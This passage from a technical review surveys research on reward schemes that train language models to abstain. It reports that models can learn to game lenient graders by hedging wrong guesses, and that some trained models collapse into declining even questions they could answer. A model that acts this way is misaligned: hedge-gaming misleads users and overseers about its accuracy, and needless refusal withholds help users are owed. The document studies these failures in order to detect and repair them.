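Wei and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. As with their fine-tuned baseline, they trained on CRAG and tested on four question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The prompt allowed "I don't know", and a larger model, Llama3.3-70B, judged answers against the references. For comparison, they trained the same models with the binary reward. The shares of declined questions below are 100% minus the shares answered correctly and incorrectly.

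| Test and model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG with documents, Llama3.1-8B | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| | Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| | Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Four sets from memory, Llama3.1-8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Four sets from memory, Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
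| | Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

On CRAG with documents, the three-way reward more than halved Llama's errors and raised its accuracy by almost eight points. The binary reward raised accuracy further, to 60.3%, so the gain comes from reinforcement learning on right answers rather than from the abstention score. The three-way reward gave 3.7 points fewer right answers than the binary reward, but also 20.1 points fewer errors. If the binary-reward model had declined the same number of questions at random, it would have lost about 14 points of right answers, so the three-way model chose which questions to decline much better than chance.

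The three-way reward reduces correct answers more when the models work without documents. Both models answered fewer questions correctly than before training, and Qwen scored ten points lower than with the binary reward. Qwen still kept almost twice as many correct answers as it did after fine-tuning on "I don't know", at a similar error rate. A model trained with the three-way reward also still solved 84.6% of GSM8K mathematics problems and declined 2.7%, whereas fine-tuning had stopped a model from solving them.

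The learned threshold didn't carry over fully to unfamiliar questions. A model that follows a 50% threshold should get more than half of its attempts right on any set of questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Llama answered 8.2% correctly and 16.0% incorrectly from memory, while Qwen answered 3.6% correctly and 5.3% incorrectly. Both models declined most of these questions but should have declined more.

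A model trained against one judge may learn that judge's quirks, so the researchers graded the CRAG answers again with two models from other families. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones was 35.6 and 39.7 points under these judges, close to the original judge's 37.2. The researchers also tried three methods of adding a reward for sound reasoning, but none improved on the plain three-way reward.

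The benefit was smaller for larger models. On CRAG with documents, the score (right minus wrong answers) rose by 22 to 32 points for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by 11 for one with 32 billion and by 8.5 for one with 70 billion. The larger models started with lower error rates (about 27%, against 38% to 45% for the smaller ones). These results don't show how much a frontier model would gain.

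### Setting the abstention reward

Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Abstention reward | Answer threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Models trained with higher thresholds declined more questions, as the formula predicts. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% should make a model stop answering the questions it has a 50% to 75% chance of getting right. The 75% model declined 9.7 percentage points more questions than the 50% model and got 6.1 points fewer right, so about 63% of the answers given up would have been right, which fits the prediction. The 50% model declined 8.6 points more than the 25% model but got only 1.1 points fewer right, so about 13% of the answers given up would have been right.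 The 25% model was apparently still attempting many questions on which its chances were well below 25%. These are net differences between separately trained models, so they are only a rough check.

The researchers conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining works best. But they compared the runs by right minus wrong answers, the score that the neutral run was trained to maximise. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the +0.5 run beats the neutral run by about 52 to 49. If an abstention loses half a point, the neutral run still beats the −0.5 run by 25 to 23. The right reward therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth to the user, although penalising abstention in training brought no benefit here even when the score also penalised it.

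Smaller models can react much more sharply. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option and kept the rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Abstention reward | Answer threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / declined |
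|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

A random pick among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a threshold of 25%, declining has no advantage even over a blind guess. Neither model declined any questions at that threshold. Multiple-choice tests are a special case because random guessing sets a minimum for *p* that open questions don't have.

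Jha and colleagues interpret the difference between the models as a sign that larger models are better calibrated internally. A simpler explanation could be accuracy, since Granite got about 47% of the questions right before training and Qwen about 67%. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would decline every question once the threshold passed its average accuracy, which would happen at a much lower threshold for Granite. Granite could tell them apart to some extent, since about 71% of the few answers it gave at a reward of 0 were right.

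They recommend moderate abstention rewards, "≈ −0.25 to 0.3", to reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. Their results for Granite contradict this, since it gave only 15% right answers at a reward of 0 and none at +0.3. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by about ten points. The rise in abstention is far too large to be chance, but the test set is too small to support a precise recommendation.

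### When a model never tries abstaining

GRPO can only compare answers that the model writes. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems with open-ended answers, Jha and colleagues told Granite to answer only if certain, and it declined 0.03% of the problems. At that rate, eight attempts at each of 8,000 training questions would produce about 20 abstentions among 64,000 answers. Almost no group of eight attempts would contain one, so the size of the abstention reward would hardly matter. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model was better at mathematics but hadn't learned to abstain. It got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and declined none.

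The researchers therefore tried two ways of fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know" before reinforcement learning. One replaced a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know", and the other, modelled on R-Tuning, replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. Random replacement does not teach the model when to decline, as Kang and colleagues' control experiment had shown, but it produces some abstentions that reinforcement learning can then reward or discourage.

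With an abstention reward of −0.5, the random version ended at 35% right, 26% wrong and 39% declined. The researchers present this favourably because it halved the original model's errors and lowered its right answers by only about ten percentage points. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it had 31 points fewer right answers and only 8 points fewer errors. The R-Tuning version did worse, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. About 60% of its replies were already "I don't know" after fine-tuning, and the researchers believe the model never recovered. They suggest using a smaller share of "I don't know" examples, perhaps 10% to 20% for the random version.

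The same preparation had a very different effect on the medical questions. The R-Tuning version of Granite declined to answer between 4% and 8% of them at every abstention reward from −0.5 to +0.1, while the version without preparation went from declining 0% at −0.5 to 78% at 0. The threshold gives the best policy for a given reward, but the policy a model learns also depends heavily on how it starts.

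### Penalties in training and warnings in the prompt

Warning a model in the prompt about penalties for wrong answers would take far less work than training it, if models acted on the warning. Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether they do, using 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They told the models that answering "I don't know" would score 0 points and that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, depending on the version of the prompt. In a control version, they offered the "I don't know" option without mentioning scores.

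On GSM8K, abstention stayed near zero at every penalty. That is reasonable at a penalty of 1, because these models solved most of the problems. But at a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is right 96% of the time loses about 3 points per question, while a model that declines everything loses none. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, no model declined any of the 1,273 questions under any condition, though error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. The exception was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o declined 4.9% of these without a stated penalty and 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%.

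The researchers argue that thousands of training steps have rewarded any answer over no answer, and that a sentence in the prompt can't undo this. In one example that supports their explanation, DeepSeek-V3 was given an ambiguous salary problem and a penalty of 5. It noted the ambiguity and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong figure. However, the experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the possibility that the models were usually confident in their wrong answers. The GPQA results also show that warnings do have some effect when questions are hard, as they did on the newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested.

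Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into training. They used Qwen3-1.7B and 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model has to work out which of five to seven people are knights and which are knaves, and a program can check the answer. They trained separate copies of the model with λ = 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the reward for abstaining was always 0.

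With λ = 0, the model almost never declined and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, it got 77.5% right and declined 19.5%, and the remaining 3% of its answers were wrong or unreadable. According to the paper's summary, errors were below 2%. The models trained with λ from 1 to 5 declined 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. Accuracy on the puzzles the models answered rose from 84% at λ = 0 to 95% at λ = 1, 97% at λ = 2 and over 99% at λ = 10. The last three figures are well above the corresponding thresholds of 50%, 67% and 91%, as expected, because the threshold applies to the least certain answer a model gives, not the average one. By the end of training with λ = 20, the model declined every puzzle.

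The researchers also scored each copy under penalties it hadn't trained with. The λ = 0 copy scored highest when errors carried no penalty, with 0.84 points per puzzle, but fell to −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The λ = 5 copy scored between 0.66 and 0.55 across the whole range. The best copy for a given penalty was usually one trained at or near that penalty. The exception was the 20-point penalty, where the λ = 10 copy scored 0.56 and the λ = 20 copy earned no points. In this setting, a developer who is unsure how heavily to penalize errors would lose little by choosing a moderately high λ.

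The limit on reply length complicates the results. The researchers cut off every reply at 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) and scored a cut-off reply at −1.5λ, worse than an ordinary error. Before training, 90% of attempts at hard puzzles ran over this limit, and the instructions told the model to decline if it couldn't finish in time. The model may therefore have abstained on many hard puzzles because it lacked the room to solve them, rather than because it would have solved them wrongly. Recalling a birthday doesn't run into such a limit, so the sharp split between easy and hard puzzles may not carry over to factual questions.

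The researchers also used abstentions to decide when to retry a puzzle. They asked the λ = 1 copy up to 64 times, stopping when it gave an answer, which raised right answers from 77.5% to 92.5% while errors stayed below 8%. The λ = 0 copy got only 88% right with a majority vote over 64 answers. The researchers also passed each puzzle through five copies, from λ = 10 to λ = 0, until one answered. This gave 88.1% right and 11.5% wrong, with an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle.

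### Questions that have no answer

No model can answer a question that leaves out necessary information, rests on a false premise or asks about something nobody knows. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) give the example of a problem that defines *x* and then asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A model should decline such a question and, they argue, state what is missing.

They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked examples and then applied GRPO to pairs of mathematics problems, one solvable and one altered so that it no longer was. About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. The rewards differ between the two types:

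| Model's reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the missing piece correctly named | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong or no explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

On an answerable question, declining scores worse than a wrong answer, so a model that recognises the question as answerable should always guess. This reward teaches the model to spot faulty questions, not to recognise the limits of its own knowledge. The relevant probability is therefore *u*, the chance that the question has no answer. Let *p* be the chance of solving it if it does have one and *c* the chance of naming the missing piece correctly if it doesn't. Declining is better when

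*u*(0.3 + 0.7*c*) > (1 − *u*)(1 + *p*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, the model should decline when *u* exceeds about 64%. Without the penalty for wrongly declining, the threshold would be 37%. In the experiments, removing the penalty also made the model decline more often. The share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 68.1% to 82.4%, but the share of answerable ones rose too, from 20.4% to 36.2%.

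On the researchers' own test of about 2,900 questions, training raised the rate of correct refusals from 9.4% to 68.1%, compared with 52.2% for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. The trained model correctly named what was missing in 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and the researchers conclude that abstention training preserves performance. But a version trained without any unanswerable questions reached 67.5% and wrongly declined only 0.5%. As with Wei and colleagues' binary reward, that version is the fair comparison, and by that standard learning to decline lowered accuracy by about ten points.

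Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage still raised refusals to 65.1%, but correct explanations to only 8.5%. The original model already declined some questions, so GRPO had abstentions to reinforce, but the model hardly ever explained them correctly. The grader also made explanations harder to learn. Of 174 sampled explanations for the mathematics problems, the small model that graded them in training rejected 94 that OpenAI's o4-mini accepted.

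Prompting worked better here than it had for Mohamadi and colleagues. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%. An example may show a model what to do more clearly than a warning does. The task is also different, since a reader can tell from the question alone that a number is missing, but not whether a model knows an obscure birthday.

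Most of their test questions came from the same collections as the fine-tuning examples, so results on other material are more informative. On two benchmarks the model had not trained on, the refusal rate for unanswerable questions rose by about ten percentage points (Abstain-QA) and nine (SelfAware). The Abstain-QA gain was 25 points on questions about people, places and other entities, but the refusal rate on exam-style questions barely changed, from 15.0% to 14.6%.

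## How abstention rewards fail and how to repair them

Training with an abstention reward can produce a model that never abstains, one that always abstains, or one whose replies score well without being more honest. The mean reward can rise in all three cases, so developers also need to log how often the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly and abstains.

### The model never abstains

Ordinary reinforcement learning from checkable answers can remove most of a model's initial tendency to abstain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply earned a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. Refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell by more than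 80% in some cases.

They then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini generated by altering solvable problems, for example by replacing a set of numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers". The model earned a reward of 1 for declining an unanswerable problem or solving an ordinary one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares each model trained with and without the unanswerable problems.

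| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | GSM8K solved | AMC23 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

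The repair worked on three models but barely worked on the smallest, which still declined almost none of the faulty mathematics problems. That model also lost ten points on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. Over-abstention probably didn't cause the loss, since the model rarely declined even faulty problems. Some of the drop may be noise because the set is so small, even though the researchers averaged eight runs.

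The factual result calls for more caution because all five sets of answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that declined every factual question, including answerable ones, would have scored 100% in that column.

The share of unanswerable questions also determines how readily the model should decline. Suppose a share *u* of questions is unanswerable, the model can't tell which ones, and it has a probability *p* of answering an answerable question correctly. Declining earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*p*, so declining is better whenever *p* is below *u*/(1 − *u*). This threshold is 11% when *u* is 10%, 25% when *u* is 20% and 43% when *u* is 30%.

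*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained to search Wikipedia before answering. When unanswerable questions made up 10%, 20% and 30% of the training questions, the model declined 6.0%, 29.3% and 52.2% of questions from three ordinary benchmarks. The share it got right fell from 47.2% with no unanswerable questions in training to 30.5% with 30%.

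When they fine-tuned the model beforehand on 5,000 searches by a stronger model, however, it declined only 1.8% of the test questions, even though 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. The researchers interpret this as stubborn overconfidence, but the test questions all have known answers, so a model that had learned to recognise faulty questions would produce the same figure.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, provide clearer evidence that abstention can disappear permanently. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions in two stages, and the second stage rewarded abstention on questions the model kept getting wrong. When the first stage rewarded only right answers, abstention fell to zero and the second stage did not restore it. The final model answered 55.5% of questions correctly and 44.5% incorrectly. When half of the first stage's questions used a reward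 that could favour abstention, the final model declined to answer 40.6% of questions.

The warning sign is a fall in the number of sampled groups that contain an abstention. Once no group contains one, the abstention reward has no effect, as Jha and colleagues found on mathematics problems. Developers therefore need to reward abstention on at least some questions from the start, or first fine-tune the model to abstain sometimes.

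### The model abstains on everything

If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −λ and declining 0, a model maximises its expected score by answering only when its probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training can instead push a model towards declining every question, including those it would almost certainly get right.

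Let *a* be the probability that the model attempts a question, and let *v* be the log-odds of an attempt, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). An attempt earns *m* = *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average. The push that training exerts on *v* is then

*a*(1 − *a*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

Here *v*₀ is the original model's log-odds, and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from that model. This would work well if every question had its own *v*. With a small β, *v* would rise on questions where an attempt earns points on average and fall on questions where it loses them.

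However, a language model uses the same parameters for all questions. Suppose it gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and λ is 4.5, which gives a threshold of 82%. An attempt at an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, but an attempt at a hard one loses 3.4. If a parameter affects both kinds equally, training therefore pushes it strongly towards declining, and the model stops answering the easy questions too.

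The model could still learn to separate the two kinds, but the factor *a*(1 − *a*) slows this learning when the model attempts few questions. The factor is 0.25 when the model attempts half of the questions and about 0.001 when it attempts one in a thousand. It multiplies both parts of the formula, so the reward's push towards answering easy questions and the pull back towards the original model weaken at the same rate.

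Developers usually rely on the drift penalty to keep a model close to its starting point, but this penalty has an upper limit. For a model that originally attempted 88% of questions, declining everything produces a drift of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At common weights of 0.001 to 0.05, the penalty subtracts at most 0.11 points per question, while declining everything in the example avoids an average loss of about 1.3 points. Che and colleagues show that measuring the drift in the opposite direction would keep the answer rate above zero, because that penalty grows without limit as answering becomes rare. A bonus for varied output, another common safeguard, weakens just as the reward does.

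In the example, the mean reward rises from about −1.3 towards 0 as the model stops answering. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. The warning sign is that coverage falls at the same time, especially on questions the model gets right when it has to answer.

The theory requires three conditions:

- Answering every question must lose points on average.
- The questions must share parameters.
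- Abstention must be one of the model's possible replies during training.

With λ = 1, answering the same mix of easy and hard questions earns 0.1 points on average, so the first condition fails and the theory predicts no collapse. In a simulation of this mix with λ = 4.5, the best policy answered 46.9% of the questions, while the trained policy answered none.

### How GRPO changes the penalty

GRPO adds a separate problem because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Take a group of *G* replies in which one attempts an answer and earns *r*, while the rest abstain and earn 0. The group mean is *r*/*G* and the standard deviation is |*r*|√(*G* − 1)/*G*. The attempt's advantage is therefore

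(*r* − *r*/*G*) ÷ (|*r*|√(*G* − 1)/*G*) = ±√(*G* − 1)

The advantage is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one, and λ cancels out. In a group of eight, a right answer gets about +2.65 and a wrong one about −2.65, whether the penalty was set to 1 point or 9. The average advantage of an attempt is (2*p* − 1)√(*G* − 1), which is positive whenever *p* is above 50%.

So when attempts are rare, the answer threshold moves to 50%. With λ = 4.5, training then encourages the model to answer questions it has a 50% to 82% chance of getting right, which the penalty was meant to discourage. When attempts are common, λ still matters, and training discourages answering those questions. Che and colleagues calculate that the two pressures balance at an answer rate on the order of 1/*G*, so the group size partly determines how often the model answers them. At λ = 1, the designed threshold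 is already 50%, so the distortion disappears.

The same cancellation happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the advantages depend on the number of each, not on the size of the gap between their scores. The exact values of the three scores affect GRPO only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

This probably explains a result from Zhang, Fan and colleagues. They gave their search model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, without fine-tuning it first. When abstaining also earned 0, the model got 49.3% of the questions right and declined 1.7%. When abstaining earned 0.05, it declined 99.9% and got none right. A reward of 0.05 should make the model decline only when its chance of being right is below 5%. But in groups without a right answer, a reward of 0.05 reinforces abstention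 as strongly as 0.9 would. Once most replies were abstentions, the 5% threshold would have risen to 50%.

Some developers discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected update per sampled reply unchanged, so it can't prevent a collapse.

### The collapse in a real model

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short questions from the factual question sets TriviaQA and PopQA. They mixed questions the model usually got right with others it usually got wrong, so that answering everything lost points on average. The model's first token had to be a marker for either answering or declining, so they could read the probability of an attempt directly. Their method didn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion couldn't have caused the result.

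They then tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well. In all three runs, the median probability of attempting one fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had stopped answering without losing the knowledge.

A control run removed the reward's influence on the questions the model usually got wrong but left the drift penalty in place. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three repetitions, which is strong evidence that penalties on the hard questions suppressed the answers to the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's gradient on a fixed set of test questions was zero and the drift penalty's was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the same step in the control, the reward's gradient had a size of 108.

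A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed by step 10, although this model abstained more at the start, attempting only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its attempt probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still declined some questions it could answer. Few developers would train for that long; Zhang, Fan and colleagues, for example, show 90 steps of training for their search model.

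These experiments cover one model family and short factual questions, in mixes built to meet the theory's first condition. Restricting the first token also makes declining much simpler than in ordinary conversation. The formal proof doesn't cover full transformers, so the evidence that real models collapse this way is experimental.

### Why the three-way reward survived on CRAG

Wei and colleagues trained models with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and saw no such collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that Wei's training questions were easy enough, perhaps with the help of retrieved documents, that answering everything earned points on average. The published scores allow a rough check. On the CRAG test questions, the untrained Llama3.1-8B scored +5.3 (right minus wrong answers) with documents and −4.4 without them. Qwen2.5-7B scored +10.6 with documents and −17.4 without them.

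The explanation therefore fits if the models were trained with documents, although Llama's margin was small. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reused the training set, which they say has 656 questions. They allowed prompts of up to 16,384 tokens, far more than a bare question needs, which suggests that documents were included. They also say that the model can't answer many of the questions from memory. If Wei and colleagues trained any of their models without documents, those models probably met the condition for collapse and still didn't collapse. After training, Llama still answered 55% of the CRAG questions from memory.

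An experiment in Wei and colleagues' appendix may be a better test, although they ran it for another reason. They replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a simple rule-based grader. The resulting model got 3.6% of the questions wrong and scored −3.6, so it got practically none right and declined about 96%. The model trained with the original grader answered 56.6% correctly.

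They blame the rule-based grader for poor training signals, and Che and colleagues' theory offers a possible mechanism. Before training, about 53% of Llama's attempts with documents were right. If a strict grader rejected even 6% of those right answers over wording, the apparent share would fall below 50% and answering everything would lose points. Neither group tested this, but it would explain a collapse on the same questions after the grader changed.

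Gao and colleagues' results support the theory on a different model family, without a restricted first token. On Natural Questions, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong, so answering everything would have lost points at λ = 1. With the three-way reward and batches of 64, the model soon declined every question and stopped learning. But it declined only 53.6% in their reported baseline run, so a negative starting score makes a collapse possible without guaranteeing it.

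Developers can check for this risk before training by having the model answer a sample of the training questions, grading the answers with the grader they plan to use, and comparing the share marked right with λ/(1 + λ). If the share is lower, they can raise it with easier questions or retrieved documents, or lower λ/(1 + λ) by choosing a smaller λ. Che and colleagues' repair has the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and applies the abstention threshold only afterwards.

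### Rewards that change with the question

Three groups have tried to prevent excessive abstention by adapting the reward to how well the model does on each question.

Gao and colleagues make the reward depend on whether the group contains a right answer. If it does, right answers earn +1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If it doesn't, abstentions earn +1 and errors −1. In a group with no right answer, this produces the same advantages as the ordinary three-way reward, because only two outcomes occur. The advantages differ only in groups with all three outcomes. For example, in a group with one right answer, one abstention and six errors, the three-way reward encourages abstention but the new one discourages it.

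The first training stage matters more. It applies the new reward to half of the questions and an ordinary binary reward to the other half, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. On the binary half, groups without a right answer have no effect. The researchers found that most of the pressure to abstain early in training came from such groups, and this stage is meant to let the model improve its answers before that pressure takes over. The second stage applies the new reward to all questions.

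| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0% | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5% |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0% | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6% | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6% | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5% |

Both KARL models answered more questions correctly than before training, but far fewer than with the binary reward. KARL scored higher than the three-way reward on right minus wrong answers for Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but lower for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). It scored higher for both models on three other question sets. Without the binary questions in the first stage, Llama got 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong, close to the three-way result, so most of the gain came from how training began.

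Pan and colleagues leave the three rewards alone and adjust the advantage of each abstention afterwards:

new advantage = old advantage + *s*(1 − 2*p̂*)

Here *p̂* is the share of correct answers among the attempts in the group, and *s* sets the strength, normally 1. Each abstention gains 1 point of advantage if every attempt failed and loses 1 if every attempt succeeded. The researchers first tried putting 1 − 2*p̂* into the reward itself, but this raised the group mean on hard questions and weakened the signal from rare correct answers. Accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the three-way reward.

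The adjustment leaves the threshold at 50% but strengthens the push on both sides of it. In groups without a right answer, it therefore adds to the pressure that Gao and colleagues tried to reduce. The models trained for only 20 steps, too few to show whether this would eventually cause a collapse.

The measured benefit is very small. Pan and colleagues tested their method on AbstentionBench, which has 31 sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. They scored abstention by F1, which is high when a model declines most unanswerable questions and few others. With Llama-3.1-8B, their method beat the three-way reward on 17 of the 31 sets. If each method were equally likely to win on each set, a result at least that good would occur by chance more than a third of the time, and each result comes from a single training run. The largest gain among the six sets shown in detail, from 95.8 to 97.9,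 corresponds to one fewer wrongly declined question. A strength of 0.3 did worse than both 0 and 0.5, which also suggests a lot of noise.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues set the abstention reward in advance for each question and then correct it during training. They first estimate the model's chance *p* of answering the question, counting anything below 5% as 5%. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns

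1 − *p*^γ − correction

The exponent γ, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Without the correction, γ = 1 means the model should answer when *p* is above 50%, and γ = 0.2 lowers this threshold to about 25%.

The correction depends on how the model's abstention rate across the whole batch compares with an expected rate, which is 1 minus the average of *p*^γ. The abstention reward falls when the model abstains more often than expected, reaching −1 if it abstains on every question, and rises when it abstains less often, reaching 1 if it never abstains. Suppose the expected rate is 30% and abstaining on a particular question would normally earn 0.3. Once the model abstains on more than about 46% of the batch, abstaining on that question scores worse than a wrong answer. The correction can therefore discourage abstention even in groups without a right answer, which a small fixed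 reward can't do.

| Start | Abstention reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| | Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| Fine-tuned on searches | Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| | Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
| | Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
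| | Adaptive, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

These are averages over three benchmarks, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder. The adaptive reward clearly helped the model that started without fine-tuning, because every positive fixed reward the researchers tried on that model led to a collapse. The advantage was smaller after fine-tuning. When both versions gave about 27% to 28% wrong answers, the adaptive one had four percentage points more right answers than the fixed one. The best adaptive and best fixed versions were nearly tied on right minus wrong answers, at 29.9 and 29.7.

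The method needs an extra pass over the training questions, and its estimates of *p* stay fixed while the model changes. The researchers also warn that the reward might teach models to decline more questions about minority cultures and low-resource languages, because models often know less about these subjects.

### The model satisfies the grader

A model may find replies that the grader is too generous in counting as abstentions. Suppose a model replies, "It may be 15 June, but I'm not sure." A lenient grader might mark this as right if the date is correct and as an abstention if it isn't, so the reply earns *p* on average. With λ = 1 and *p* = 40%, a plain answer earns −0.2 on average, "I don't know" earns 0, and the hedged guess earns 0.4, so the model would learn to guess at everything and add a disclaimer.

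If the grader excuses even a small share ν of wrong hedged answers, the effective penalty falls from λ to λ(1 − ν). With λ = 1 and ν = 20%, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 50% to about 44%.

There is little direct evidence that models exploit this during training. Che and colleagues consider language-model judges that give credit for hedged text, but only in a theoretical analysis, which finds that confidence training becomes less accurate in proportion to how often judges do this. They graded their own experiments with a program. Developers can check for the problem by counting replies that both give an answer and express doubt. A sharp rise in such replies would be a warning sign, particularly if a second judge scores them lower.

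The simplest repair is to treat any reply that names an answer as an attempt. Shi and colleagues had the model put its final reply in a box and accepted a refusal only if the box contained exactly "I don't know." This closes the loophole, but a model that correctly explains what is missing without using the phrase gets no reward. Their training questions also led to undeserved rewards. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems that o3-mini had altered to be unanswerable and judged about 87% of the changes correct, so roughly one in eight was faulty. Even after discussing their differences, the two agreed only moderately.

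Pan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two models they trained, to grade answers both during training and in the final test, so any error it rewarded in training could also raise the test score. AbstentionBench had found that this judge agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time, which is low for measuring differences of one or two points. Wei and colleagues' check with judges from two other model families is a better safeguard, and people can also read a sample of replies.

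Grading only the final reply cannot show whether the model had a good reason to abstain. Wei and colleagues had the reasoning behind the untrained Llama's replies scored. The average score was 92% for right answers, 12.1% for wrong answers and 0% for abstentions, though the zero may partly reflect how the scoring treated replies without an answer. Training with the three-way reward raised the average reasoning score over all replies from 50.2% to 56.6%. Adding the reasoning score to the reward raised that average to 59.1%, but lowered the difference between right and wrong answers from 37.2 to 36.1.

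## Calibration rewards: training stated confidence by reinforcement learning

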